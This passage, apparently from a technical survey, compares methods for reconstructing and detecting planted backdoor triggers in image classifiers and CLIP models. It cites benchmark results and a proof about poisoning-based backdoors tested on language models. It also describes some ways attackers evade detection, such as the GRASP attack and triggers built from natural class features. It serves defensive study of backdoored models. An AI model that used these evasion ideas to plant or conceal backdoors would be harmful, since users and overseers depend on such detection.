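| PubFig, patch over facial features | 0.99 | 0.0708 | 0.99 | 0.22% |
| MNIST, sinusoidal signal | 0.96 | 0.2290 | 0.99 | 2.17% |
| GTSRB, sinusoidal signal | 0.97 | 0.2897 | 0.82 | 2.60% |

Across the six settings, the planted trigger's success rate after repair rises with every increase in pixel difference. But six is a small sample, and both large differences come from the sinusoidal signal. That signal covers the whole image, which could make it harder to reconstruct and, for separate reasons, harder to remove. In the other four settings, the success rate after repair varies by less than 0.2 percentage points. A better test would retrain copies of the same backdoored model on reconstructions of different precision.

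The sinusoidal signal on MNIST also shows that a reconstructed trigger can work without closely matching the planted one. Its reconstruction caused misclassification in 99% of images despite a pixel difference of 0.2290, about 44 times as large as for the single patch.

The evidence on detection is somewhat stronger because *Isolate Trigger* also tested other methods on the same attacks. On PubFig, its own method had a pixel difference of 0.0708 and identified 99% of the poisoned classes. Neural Cleanse had a difference of 0.1534 and identified 95%. GangSweep, which uses a generative network, identified 56%, and an optimized version of Qiao and colleagues' method identified 50%, both with differences of about 0.5. The methods with smaller differences found more backdoors, although the methods also differ in how they decide whether a class is suspicious.

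### The cost of finding any working trigger

If many triggers work, finding one should be easier. Hwang and Seok analyse this for a defender who can only submit images to the model and read the predicted labels. The defender knows the target label and has a public list of candidate triggers.

The simplest strategy is to draw candidates at random and test each on several images. If 1% of the candidates work, 369 draws have about a 97.5% chance of including at least one that does. If 10% work, 37 draws are enough. The defender also needs enough test images to tell working candidates from failing ones, which is difficult when a candidate's success rate is close to the required threshold. Having more working candidates makes this search easier, even though it makes the planted trigger harder to identify.

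A defender who chooses each query based on earlier answers may do better, but success rates alone do not determine by how much. To prove this, Hwang and Seok constructed two families of H possible models. The defender knows all the models in the family but not which one they are querying. In both families, every candidate has the same success rate on the corresponding model, and for a randomly chosen model, each query returns each label equally often. The families differ in which models return which wrong labels.

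With H = 48 possible models, the best strategy needs five queries in the easier family and 15 in the harder one. In the easier family, each query can halve the remaining candidates among the 32 models that are hardest to tell apart, so five queries identify the right one. In the harder family, an unlucky answer eliminates only one model. As H increases, the number of queries grows with log H in the easier family and in proportion to H in the harder one. If the defender learns only whether the model returned the target label, both families need H − 1 queries, which is 47 here.

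Hwang and Seok reproduced these results with ResNet18 classifiers they trained on CIFAR-10 to return the required labels. The experiment shows that real networks can behave this way, but not that backdoored models usually do. The analysis also places no limit on computing time between queries. UNICORN's defender can access gradients but has no list of possible models, does not know the target label and faces infinitely many candidate transformations. The query counts therefore do not predict how long its search will take.

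### Whether poisoning can hide a trigger

No practical defender could reconstruct a trigger that worked like a digital signature, which is easy to check but hard to forge. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker cannot plant such a trigger if the attacker's rule for recognizing triggers enters training only through the labels of poisoned data.

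The proof treats training as a way of learning that rule. Suppose an attacker trains a model on labelled examples so that its backdoor activates on triggered inputs and not on others. A defender with equally many examples can run the same training procedure and use the resulting model to recognize triggers. If the procedure produces a model that misses at most 5% of triggered inputs and activates on at most 3% of others, the defender's model will be wrong on at most 5% of inputs overall. An attacker therefore cannot use poisoning to plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

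Kaneko tested this with language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and secret rules about sequences of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on one secret position, the attackers' models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders reconstructed it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When it depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both sides stayed at about 50%, the level of random guessing. The attackers' models had largely memorized their training examples but could not apply the rule to new ones.

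The proof assumes that the defender has full access to the model, knows the training procedure and has as many labelled examples as the attacker used, including triggered ones. The last requirement is hard to meet. The attacker in the yellow-patch example trained on 50,000 images, about 2,500 of them with the patch, whereas UNICORN's defender has 100 clean images and none with the patch. Under Kaneko's result, nothing prevents reconstruction once the defender has suitable examples, but the defender still has to obtain them. The result also does not cover attackers who edit the weights directly, manipulate the randomness of training or optimize the training images against a secret rule.

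Existing reconstruction methods can sometimes supply the examples. In another experiment, the trigger consisted of up to ten text strings that all had to be present. Kaneko used a reconstruction method to propose inputs and labelled them by the backdoored model's response. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight, it needed roughly three times as many, and with ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

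"Reconstruction" here means a classifier that separates triggered inputs from others, not a picture of the trigger. The guarantee covers only inputs similar to those in the training sample, so if the attacker used only yellow patches, it does not cover how the backdoored model will respond to an orange one.

### What each use requires

Detection can succeed under the functional standard, which requires only that the reconstructed trigger work. Neural Cleanse flagged both Trojan Attack models even though their reconstructed triggers used mostly different neurons from the planted ones. A working trigger is enough to identify a backdoored model only if reconstruction under the same constraints does not also find working triggers in clean models.

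To be useful for filtering inputs, a reconstructed trigger must affect the same neurons as the trigger the attacker will use, but its pixels need not match exactly. Wang, Yao and colleagues built a filter that rejects an image if it strongly activates the neurons associated with the reconstructed trigger. With a threshold that rejected 5% of clean images, the filter missed fewer than 1.63% of images with the planted trigger in the BadNets models, and 4.3% and 28.5% in the two Trojan models.

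Repair by pruning has the same requirement, as Trojan Square shows. Retraining has a looser one because it adjusts weights throughout the network and doesn't require the defender to select neurons. A trigger that meets only the functional standard may be enough for retraining, but Qiao and colleagues' results suggest that using a range of working triggers is safer than relying on one. Testing the repaired model only with the reconstructed trigger cannot confirm that the planted one has stopped working.

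Attribution requires a reconstruction that meets the pixel standard, or the equivalent standard for a filter or a warp. To find the poisoned images in a training set, an investigator has to look for the pattern the attacker inserted. In the Trojan models, the reconstructed triggers appeared in different places from the planted ones, so a search for the reconstructed triggers would miss the attacker's images. Similar reconstructed triggers in two models would not prove a common attacker, because the similarity could come from a weakness that both networks learned from clean data.

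## Methods that relax or replace the constraints

Five methods published between 2023 and 2026 look for backdoors with fewer limits on the input than UNICORN, or with different ones. None learns a transformation together with its inverse, so none needs a limit on reconstruction error. Most also drop the mask-size budget.

*Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers* (Sun and Kolter, 2023) presents SmoothInv. BTI-DBF, by Xu, Huang and colleagues, uses a one-way generator. BAN is by Xu, Liu and colleagues. CLIP-Inspector, by Jindal and colleagues, and *InverTune* are for models that match images with text.

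| Method | Limit on the changed area | Limit on the overall change | What else narrows the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothInv | None | Euclidean norm of at most 5 or 10 | The classifier is made robust to noise |
| BTI-DBF | None | Distance from the original of at most 0.3 | Features needed for normal classification must stay the same |
| BAN | None | None | No trigger search; it disturbs the model's neurons instead |
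| InverTune | Penalty on mask size | Penalty on low SSIM | Image features must stay close to the original's |
| CLIP-Inspector | None | No value changes by more than 4 levels | Labels are compared with each other |

### Making the classifier robust

SmoothInv starts from a single clean image x and looks for an array p to add to it. For a candidate label y, it solves

minimize, over p, −log G_y(x + p), subject to ‖p‖ ≤ ε.

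G_y is the probability that a smoothed version of the classifier assigns to label y. To compute it, the program makes 40 copies of the image, adds different Gaussian noise to each, and averages the classifier's outputs.

This averaging has much of the same effect as a mask penalty. Neural Cleanse needs its penalty because an unrestricted search tends to settle on faint changes scattered over the whole image. Such changes often depend on small ripples in the classifier's output, which averaging over noise smooths out. Suppose the output rises and falls like a sine wave as the image changes in some direction. Averaging over noise with standard deviation σ multiplies the height of a wave with angular frequency ω by exp(−ω²σ²/2). With σ = 0.25 and pixel values from 0 to 1, a wave that repeats every 0.1 practically disappears, while one that repeats every 2 keeps 73% of its height. The gradient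 then mostly reflects features to which the classifier responds strongly and consistently.

Sun and Kolter build on earlier findings that the gradients of robust classifiers reveal recognizable features of a class. A backdoored model has learned the trigger as a feature of the target class, so they expected the gradients to reveal the trigger too. They tested four models with patch triggers, using ten starting images for each. The table shows how often each trigger worked.

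| Planted trigger | Planted | Neural Cleanse | Same search without smoothing | SmoothInv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polygon, 1,126 pixels | 100% | 12.2% | 36.0% | 88.0% |
| 30×30 square | 54.0% | 16.0% | 54.0% | 88.2% |
| Pattern of 9 pixels | 99.3% | 0% | 84.1% | 99.5% |
| Single pixel | 79.7% | 0% | 84.9% | 99.5% |

Smoothing adds 52 and 34 percentage points for the two large triggers but only about 15 for the small ones. The search already works well on small triggers without smoothing, so most of its advantage over Neural Cleanse there must come from something else. Neural Cleanse was also at a disadvantage because it normally uses many images.

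A second version of SmoothInv uses a diffusion model, a network trained to clean up noisy images, to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it. This version did worse than the one without denoising on all four models. Sun and Kolter attribute this to the denoiser weakening the trigger as well as removing the noise. Without denoising, the noisy copies are hard to classify correctly, but this matters little as long as the trigger still activates the backdoor.

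The limit on the norm of p still restricts what the search can return. The planted polygon changes an image by an average norm of 47.5 and the square by 25.1. SmoothInv allows at most 10, so it cannot return either trigger in full. For the polygon, it produced a concentrated region of green pixels on the object where the attacker had placed the trigger. For the square, it produced small isolated patches in some of the right colours. The 9-pixel pattern has a norm of only 3.1, and SmoothInv placed a similar pattern in the correct corner.

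The limit alone would not exclude universal perturbations. A perturbation with a norm of 10, spread evenly over a 224×224 colour image, changes each value by about 6.6 brightness levels.

The reported success rates are also somewhat optimistic for a defender who has only one image. For each starting image, Sun and Kolter tried eight combinations of noise level and norm limit and reported the trigger with the highest success rate, which can't be measured without other images. Their test for the target label also requires other clean images, because it checks whether the reconstructed trigger works on them. Only the correct label passed this test in the four models, but they left backdoor detection in general to future work.

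### Separating features before the search

BTI-DBF replaces the mask on the input with a mask on the classifier's internal activations. Like UNICORN, it splits the classifier into A (image to activations) and B (activations to label). Its first step looks for the activations that the model needs to classify clean images correctly:

minimize, over m, the average of L(B(m ⊙ A(x)), y) − L(B((1 − m) ⊙ A(x)), y).

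Here y is the image's true label. The first term favors a mask that keeps enough information to predict y. The second favors a mask that leaves out activations that are useless for predicting y, which should include those that respond to the trigger.

The second step trains a generator G to alter the image. If d is the difference A(x) − A(G(x)), the search solves

minimize, over G, the average of ‖m ⊙ d‖ − ‖(1 − m) ⊙ d‖, subject to ‖x − G(x)‖ ≤ τ.

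The generator thus learns to preserve the useful activations and change the others as much as possible. Neither formula includes a target label, so the defender runs one search instead of the ten that UNICORN needs for CIFAR-10. Afterwards, the defender identifies the target label as the one the model gives most often to the altered images.

Since G has no mask, τ is the only direct limit on visible change. Xu, Huang and colleagues set τ to 0.3 and found that values between 0.2 and 0.3 worked best for every attack they tried. They suggest the Euclidean norm as one possible distance, but with pixel values from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.3 would exclude even a black 2×2 square on a mid-grey background, a change with a norm of about 1.7. If τ instead limits the mean squared error of normalized pixel values, as in FeatureRE, it permits a typical change of about 28 brightness levels on CIFAR-10, compared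 with 20 under FeatureRE's own limit.

Separating the features raised the share of trials in which BTI-DBF identified the correct target label on CIFAR-10 from 22–68%, depending on the attack, to 98–100%.

However, the first step can appear to succeed without separating anything. If m covers every activation, B receives only zeros from the other group and gives the same answer for every image. With ten labels, a model that spreads its probability evenly has a loss of about 2.3, which the formula treats as a successful separation. Xu, Liu and colleagues found that this happened in practice. In their tests on ResNet18, BTI-DBF detected only 5 of 20 models with a patch, 7 of 20 with a warp and none of 20 with a blended picture. When they added a penalty on the size of the mask, it detected 18, 18 and 20. The method therefore still needed a limit on mask size, but on activations instead of pixels.

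### Disturbing the neurons

BAN leaves the input unchanged and first searches for the small changes to the model's weights that most increase its errors on clean images. For CIFAR-10, each neuron's weights and bias can change by up to 30%. The resulting errors are spread over many labels in a clean model. In a backdoored model, some neurons form a shortcut to the target label, so disturbing them makes the model assign that label to many clean images.

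The effect varied between runs, so Xu, Liu and colleagues amplify it with the penalized mask from their corrected version of BTI-DBF. They remove the activations needed for normal classification and pass on the rest. If the disturbed model then assigns a large share of clean images to one label, BAN classifies it as backdoored.

This avoids having to specify how small or similar a trigger should be, but it requires other settings instead. The limit on weight changes is 30% for CIFAR-10 and 10% for a 200-class subset of ImageNet. The weight of the mask penalty needs more careful tuning. In one example, the mask covered 96% of the activations at a penalty weight of 0.7, 7% at 0.8 and 0.3% at 0.9. Xu, Liu and colleagues used 0.75. A defender can choose this weight by looking at the mask's size, without knowing whether the model has a backdoor.

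BAN also does not reconstruct the trigger. It can flag a model and help repair it, but it cannot help filter inputs or find poisoned images in a training set.

### Independent tests of UNICORN and FeatureRE

Xu, Huang and colleagues tested UNICORN and FeatureRE with their default settings on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and a 100-class subset of ImageNet. For each attack, they counted how often each method identified the correct target label in 50 trials. Each cell gives the average for patches and blended pictures, followed by the average for warps, colour quantization and the input-aware attack.

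| Method | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 100% / 17% | 99% / 25% | 98% / 14% |
| FeatureRE | 87% / 19% | 96% / 23% | 90% / 25% |
| UNICORN | 98% / 46% | 96% / 28% | 94% / 34% |
| BTI-DBF | 100% / 99% | 95% / 100% | 99% / 98% |

FeatureRE and UNICORN were designed for the second group of attacks, but on GTSRB they did little better against them than Neural Cleanse. Most of these results are above chance (10% on CIFAR-10, about 2% on GTSRB and 1% on the ImageNet subset) but too low to be useful.

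Xu, Liu and colleagues asked the simpler question of whether each method could tell backdoored CIFAR-10 models from clean ones. They used three network designs, with 20 models for each design and attack. The table shows how many models out of 60 each method flagged, with BTI-DBF in its corrected version.

| Models | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BTI-DBF, corrected | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
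| Clean | 0 | 10 | 20 | 9 | 0 |
| Patch | 56 | 46 | 49 | 53 | 59 |
| Blended | 59 | 48 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Warp | 34 | 47 | 55 | 48 | 59 |
| Input-aware | 0 | 37 | 44 | 54 | 59 |
| Quantization | 9 | 33 | 40 | 50 | 58 |

Across all 360 models, accuracy was 60.6% for Neural Cleanse, 72.5% for FeatureRE, 78.6% for UNICORN, 86.4% for the corrected BTI-DBF and 97.2% for BAN. This average favours methods that flag many models, because five sixths of the models have backdoors. If the clean and backdoored groups count equally, UNICORN scores 73.8%, slightly below Neural Cleanse (76.3%) and FeatureRE (76.8%). BAN still leads with 98.3%.

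These results are well below the original claims. According to Reese and colleagues, FeatureRE had 93% detection accuracy, and UNICORN averaged 95% in its own detection tests. UNICORN's better-known 95.60% is the success rate of its reconstructed triggers, so it is not comparable with the figures in either table.

On ResNet18, UNICORN's accuracy on the patch and warp attacks was lower in the new tests than in the original ones, mostly because of false alarms. It flagged six of 20 clean models, up from one. The number of backdoored models it missed rose from one to two for the patch attack and fell from two to zero for the warp attack. FeatureRE's accuracy on the input-aware attack fell mostly because it missed five backdoored models instead of one. It also flagged two clean models instead of one.

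Differences in settings may explain part of this. Xu, Liu and colleagues report that FeatureRE failed even on patch triggers with its default limits, so they loosened them. With UNICORN's defaults, the reconstructed triggers worked so well on every model that the method flagged all the clean ones, so the team chose new values, including a mask size of 0.01 and an SSIM loss bound of 0.1. If these values use the original scales, the mask-size budget fell from 10% to 1% and the minimum SSIM rose from 0.85 to 0.90. In UNICORN's own threshold tests, a 1% budget made the reconstructed trigger much less similar to the planted one. The new settings may therefore have reduced false alarms but made the reconstructions worse.

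The groups also trained their models differently. Xu, Liu and colleagues used a starting learning rate of 0.01 for 200 passes through the data, while Xu, Huang and colleagues used 0.1 for 300. One group used a 3×3 pattern as the trigger, and the other used a random 2×2 square. A threshold that works on one group's models may therefore not work on another's.

Another reason for caution is that both groups were comparing older methods with their own. In its original tests on CIFAR-10, BTI-DBF identified the target label in every trial with patch and blended-image attacks, but it did very poorly on the same kinds of attack when Xu, Liu and colleagues tested it. The two tests measure different things, but this can hardly explain the whole difference. BAN's results also need independent testing.

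In the SSDT attack, the trigger varies between images and works only on images from one source class. Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN detected none of the 20 models with this backdoor, while the corrected BTI-DBF and BAN detected all 20. A search that requires one change to work on images from every class excludes such a trigger, even if the limits on size and similarity are loose.

### Repair and running time

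FeatureRE's repair results are similarly mixed. Reese and colleagues cite an attack success rate of 0.26% after repair. In both independent tests on CIFAR-10, FeatureRE reduced the success rate of planted warping and input-aware triggers to below 0.5%, but quantization triggers still succeeded at least 98% of the time. Patch triggers succeeded 35% of the time in one test and almost 100% in the other.

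The successes are weak evidence of how well FeatureRE reconstructed the triggers. Xu, Liu and colleagues found that retraining on clean images alone reduced the success rate to 1.1% for the warp, 0.5% for the input-aware trigger and even to 4.5% for quantization. Averaged over five attacks, the planted trigger's success rate after repair was 2.2% with BAN, 24.5% with the original BTI-DBF, 38.8% with plain retraining and 47.5% with FeatureRE.

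The newer methods are also much faster because they do not search label by label. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, BAN took 56 seconds per model, BTI-DBF 77 and FeatureRE 298. UNICORN took more than 20 minutes in the comparison by Xu, Huang and colleagues. The gap grows with the number of labels. On the 200-class subset of ImageNet, BAN took 19 minutes and BTI-DBF 97. FeatureRE took more than two hours for a single label, so inspecting all 200 would have taken over 400 hours.

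### Image-text models: InverTune

CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with short texts such as "a photo of a mushroom". It converts the image and each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and chooses the text whose embedding is most similar to the image's. Any text can serve as a label, so a defender cannot search through all possible labels.

*InverTune* therefore identifies the target label before it looks for the trigger. It constructs a universal perturbation with no particular target, adds it to clean images, and checks which label becomes more common. In a model whose target label was "mushroom", the share of images given that label rose by about 97 percentage points. The next largest increase, about 2 points, was for "agaric", a kind of mushroom. Universal perturbations cause false alarms in other searches, but here they help identify the target because the backdoor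 makes the model unusually easy to push towards one label.

The search for the trigger then uses the familiar mask m and pattern t on the pixels and minimizes

5·L_align + 0.5·L_emb + 1·(1 − SSIM(x̃, x)) + 0.01·|m|.

The first term, L_align, is low when the altered image x̃ matches the target text better than it matches the other texts. The second, L_emb, is the distance between the embeddings of the altered and original images. It keeps the altered image from moving further towards the target than necessary. The last two terms penalize visible change and mask size.

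Unlike UNICORN, InverTune sets no thresholds, so the optimizer always trades each term off against the others. If |m| is the plain sum of the mask entries, as the formula suggests, covering 100 more pixels adds as much to the loss as lowering SSIM from 1 to 0. The weights have a large effect on the result. The table gives the success rate of the reconstructed trigger, averaged over six attacks, when one weight changes and the others stay at their defaults.

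| SSIM weight | Success rate | Mask weight | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83.1% | 0.005 | 86.1% |
| 1 (default) | 84.4% | 0.01 (default) | 84.4% |
| 5 | 66.3% | 0.05 | 39.4% |
| 10 | 48.5% | 0.1 | 26.1% |

The mask penalty hurts reconstruction most when the trigger covers the whole image, a known problem that also occurs in this new kind of model. At a penalty weight of 0.1, the reconstructed trigger still worked on 43% of images when the planted trigger was a patch, but on only 10% when it was a blended picture and 0.05% when it was a sinusoidal signal.

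InverTune keeps both limits because an attacker wants the altered image to look like the original. The tests give little evidence that the limits help, since the lightest mask penalty produced the highest average success rate. But success rate does not measure whether a looser search returns a less faithful trigger or finds more triggers in clean models.

InverTune repairs the model by retraining the neurons that respond most to the reconstructed trigger. On ImageNet labels, this reduced the planted triggers' success rates from 80–98% to about 1% or less. Skipping the trigger search and repairing with the universal perturbation instead left the planted triggers with an average success rate of 53%, even though the perturbation was good enough to identify the target label.

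### Image-text models: CLIP-Inspector

Instead of using a mask, CLIP-Inspector limits the change to each pixel value to 4 levels. The outside company that adapts CLIP trains only a small additional network that adjusts the text prompts, so defences that look for damage to CLIP's image encoder find none. The main attack, BadCLIP, is different from the attack of the same name in the InverTune tests.

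Jindal and colleagues search for triggers using 1,000 unlabelled photographs that show none of the candidate classes. Unrelated images work because these backdoors also work on images far from the model's intended task. The researchers optimise each trigger to raise the candidate label's score above that of its strongest competitor. With this objective, reconstructed triggers had a success rate of 91.1% for BadCLIP's target labels, compared with 81.5% with the usual classification loss. The triggers were 5% to 10% less effective with 500 photographs and 50% to 60% less effective with 100.

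Universal perturbations can also fit within the limit of 4 levels, but for labels without a backdoor, the reconstructed triggers worked on only 4.6% of images on average. Such perturbations may be hard to find within this limit, since the examples for clean networks described earlier used changes of about 7 to 10 levels. CLIP-Inspector also compares labels with each other, as Neural Cleanse does, and flags a model if one label has both an unusually high success rate and an unusually low loss.

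Jindal and colleagues tested 50 models, one clean and four backdoored for each of ten datasets. CLIP-Inspector classified 47 correctly, wrongly flagging one clean model and missing two backdoored ones. Labelling every model backdoored would have been correct 40 times, so a better measure is the AUC, the probability that a random backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. The AUC was 0.973 for CLIP-Inspector, 0.687 for the mask-free method by Tao, Shen and colleagues, and 0.495 for Neural Cleanse, which is no better than chance. All three of CLIP-Inspector's errors occurred on datasets whose classes are hard to tell apart, such as types of aircraft.

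BadCLIP's planted trigger had an SSIM of 0.96. CLIP-Inspector's triggers averaged 0.93, compared with 0.76 for Neural Cleanse and 0.63 for Tao, Shen and colleagues' method. The latter two methods try to change few pixels, but they altered the images more by this measure and would have failed UNICORN's bound of 0.85. However, CLIP-Inspector's search used the attacker's own limit, which a defender would not normally know. CLIP-Inspector still detected most of the models with blended and warped triggers.

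An attacker can try to make the backdoor respond only to the exact planted trigger. Jindal and colleagues simulated this by training models to classify images correctly when the trigger was slightly altered. CLIP-Inspector's reconstructed triggers became about 20% less successful but still revealed the backdoors. The planted trigger's success rate fell even more, by 30% to 40%.

### Results from the US programme

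TrojAI, the US programme on backdoors, provides a broader test because its evaluators hid the test models from the competing teams. Reese and colleagues list trigger reconstruction results for 17 rounds. The table gives the AUC of the best listed team in each.

| Task | Rounds | Best AUC in each round |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 5 | 0.86 to 0.93 |
| Text classification and other language tasks | 5 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
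| Object detection | 2 | 0.93 and 0.96 |
| Game-playing agents | 2 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| Cybersecurity | 2 | 0.71 and 0.99 |
| Large language models | 1 | 1.00 |

The best team reached at least 0.90 in 15 of the 17 rounds, but the list is a favourable selection. It covers only the rounds in which these methods performed acceptably, which Reese and colleagues describe as more than half of the total. It also includes methods that do not reconstruct a trigger. The perfect scores for game-playing agents came from a method that examines how sensitive an agent's decisions are to changes in its observations. One of the two teams with a perfect score for language models reconstructed the text that the backdoor makes the model produce, instead of the trigger.

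Results also varied widely between teams. In the four early image rounds, the best AUC was always above 0.90, while one team scored between 0.61 and 0.71 in the three rounds it is listed for. That team's cross-entropy losses ranged from 1.35 to 6.19, compared with 0.69 for answering "50%" for every model, which means it often assigned high probability to the wrong answer.

Some of the successful methods relied on resources that an ordinary defender would lack. One team narrowed its search for image triggers by favouring patterns with few separate pieces, and the search returned several different candidates for each model. A second network, trained on a large collection of example models already known to be clean or backdoored, then classified the candidates as genuine or not. Accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of example models.

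Running time was a serious obstacle in object detection, where a search has to consider many possible boxes in each image as well as many labels. Teams had ten minutes per model, but existing methods such as Neural Cleanse took 50 hours on average. *ODSCAN*, a method developed in the programme, reduced the time to a few hundred seconds by concentrating on the most promising boxes and allowing only polygon-shaped triggers. On 594 models, its average accuracy was 0.94, compared with 0.61 for methods adapted from image classification. The polygon constraint suited these tests because an attacker can attach a patch to a real object more easily than apply a colour filter to a whole scene.

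Reese and colleagues add that trigger reconstruction often needs careful tuning before it finds meaningful patterns, and that attackers can make it harder. The *GRASP* attack changes how the model behaves around triggered images so that a gradient search is less likely to find the trigger.

They list triggers that look like ordinary data as another limitation. Success rates alone may not distinguish these triggers from natural weaknesses in a clean model. In object detection, patches that nobody had planted sometimes worked on more than half of images, while reconstructions of planted triggers often worked on only 50% to 70%.

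*Ex-Ray*, another method from the programme, tries to distinguish planted triggers from natural differences between classes by comparing the features they use. For two classes such as cats and ships, it finds the smallest set of neurons whose activations can be swapped to turn each class into the other. It then does the same for cat images with and without the reconstructed trigger. If the two sets overlap strongly, *Ex-Ray* treats the trigger as a natural difference between cats and ships and doesn't count it as a backdoor. This raised the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%. An attacker might be able to avoid detection by making a trigger from typical features of ships, because it might look just as natural.
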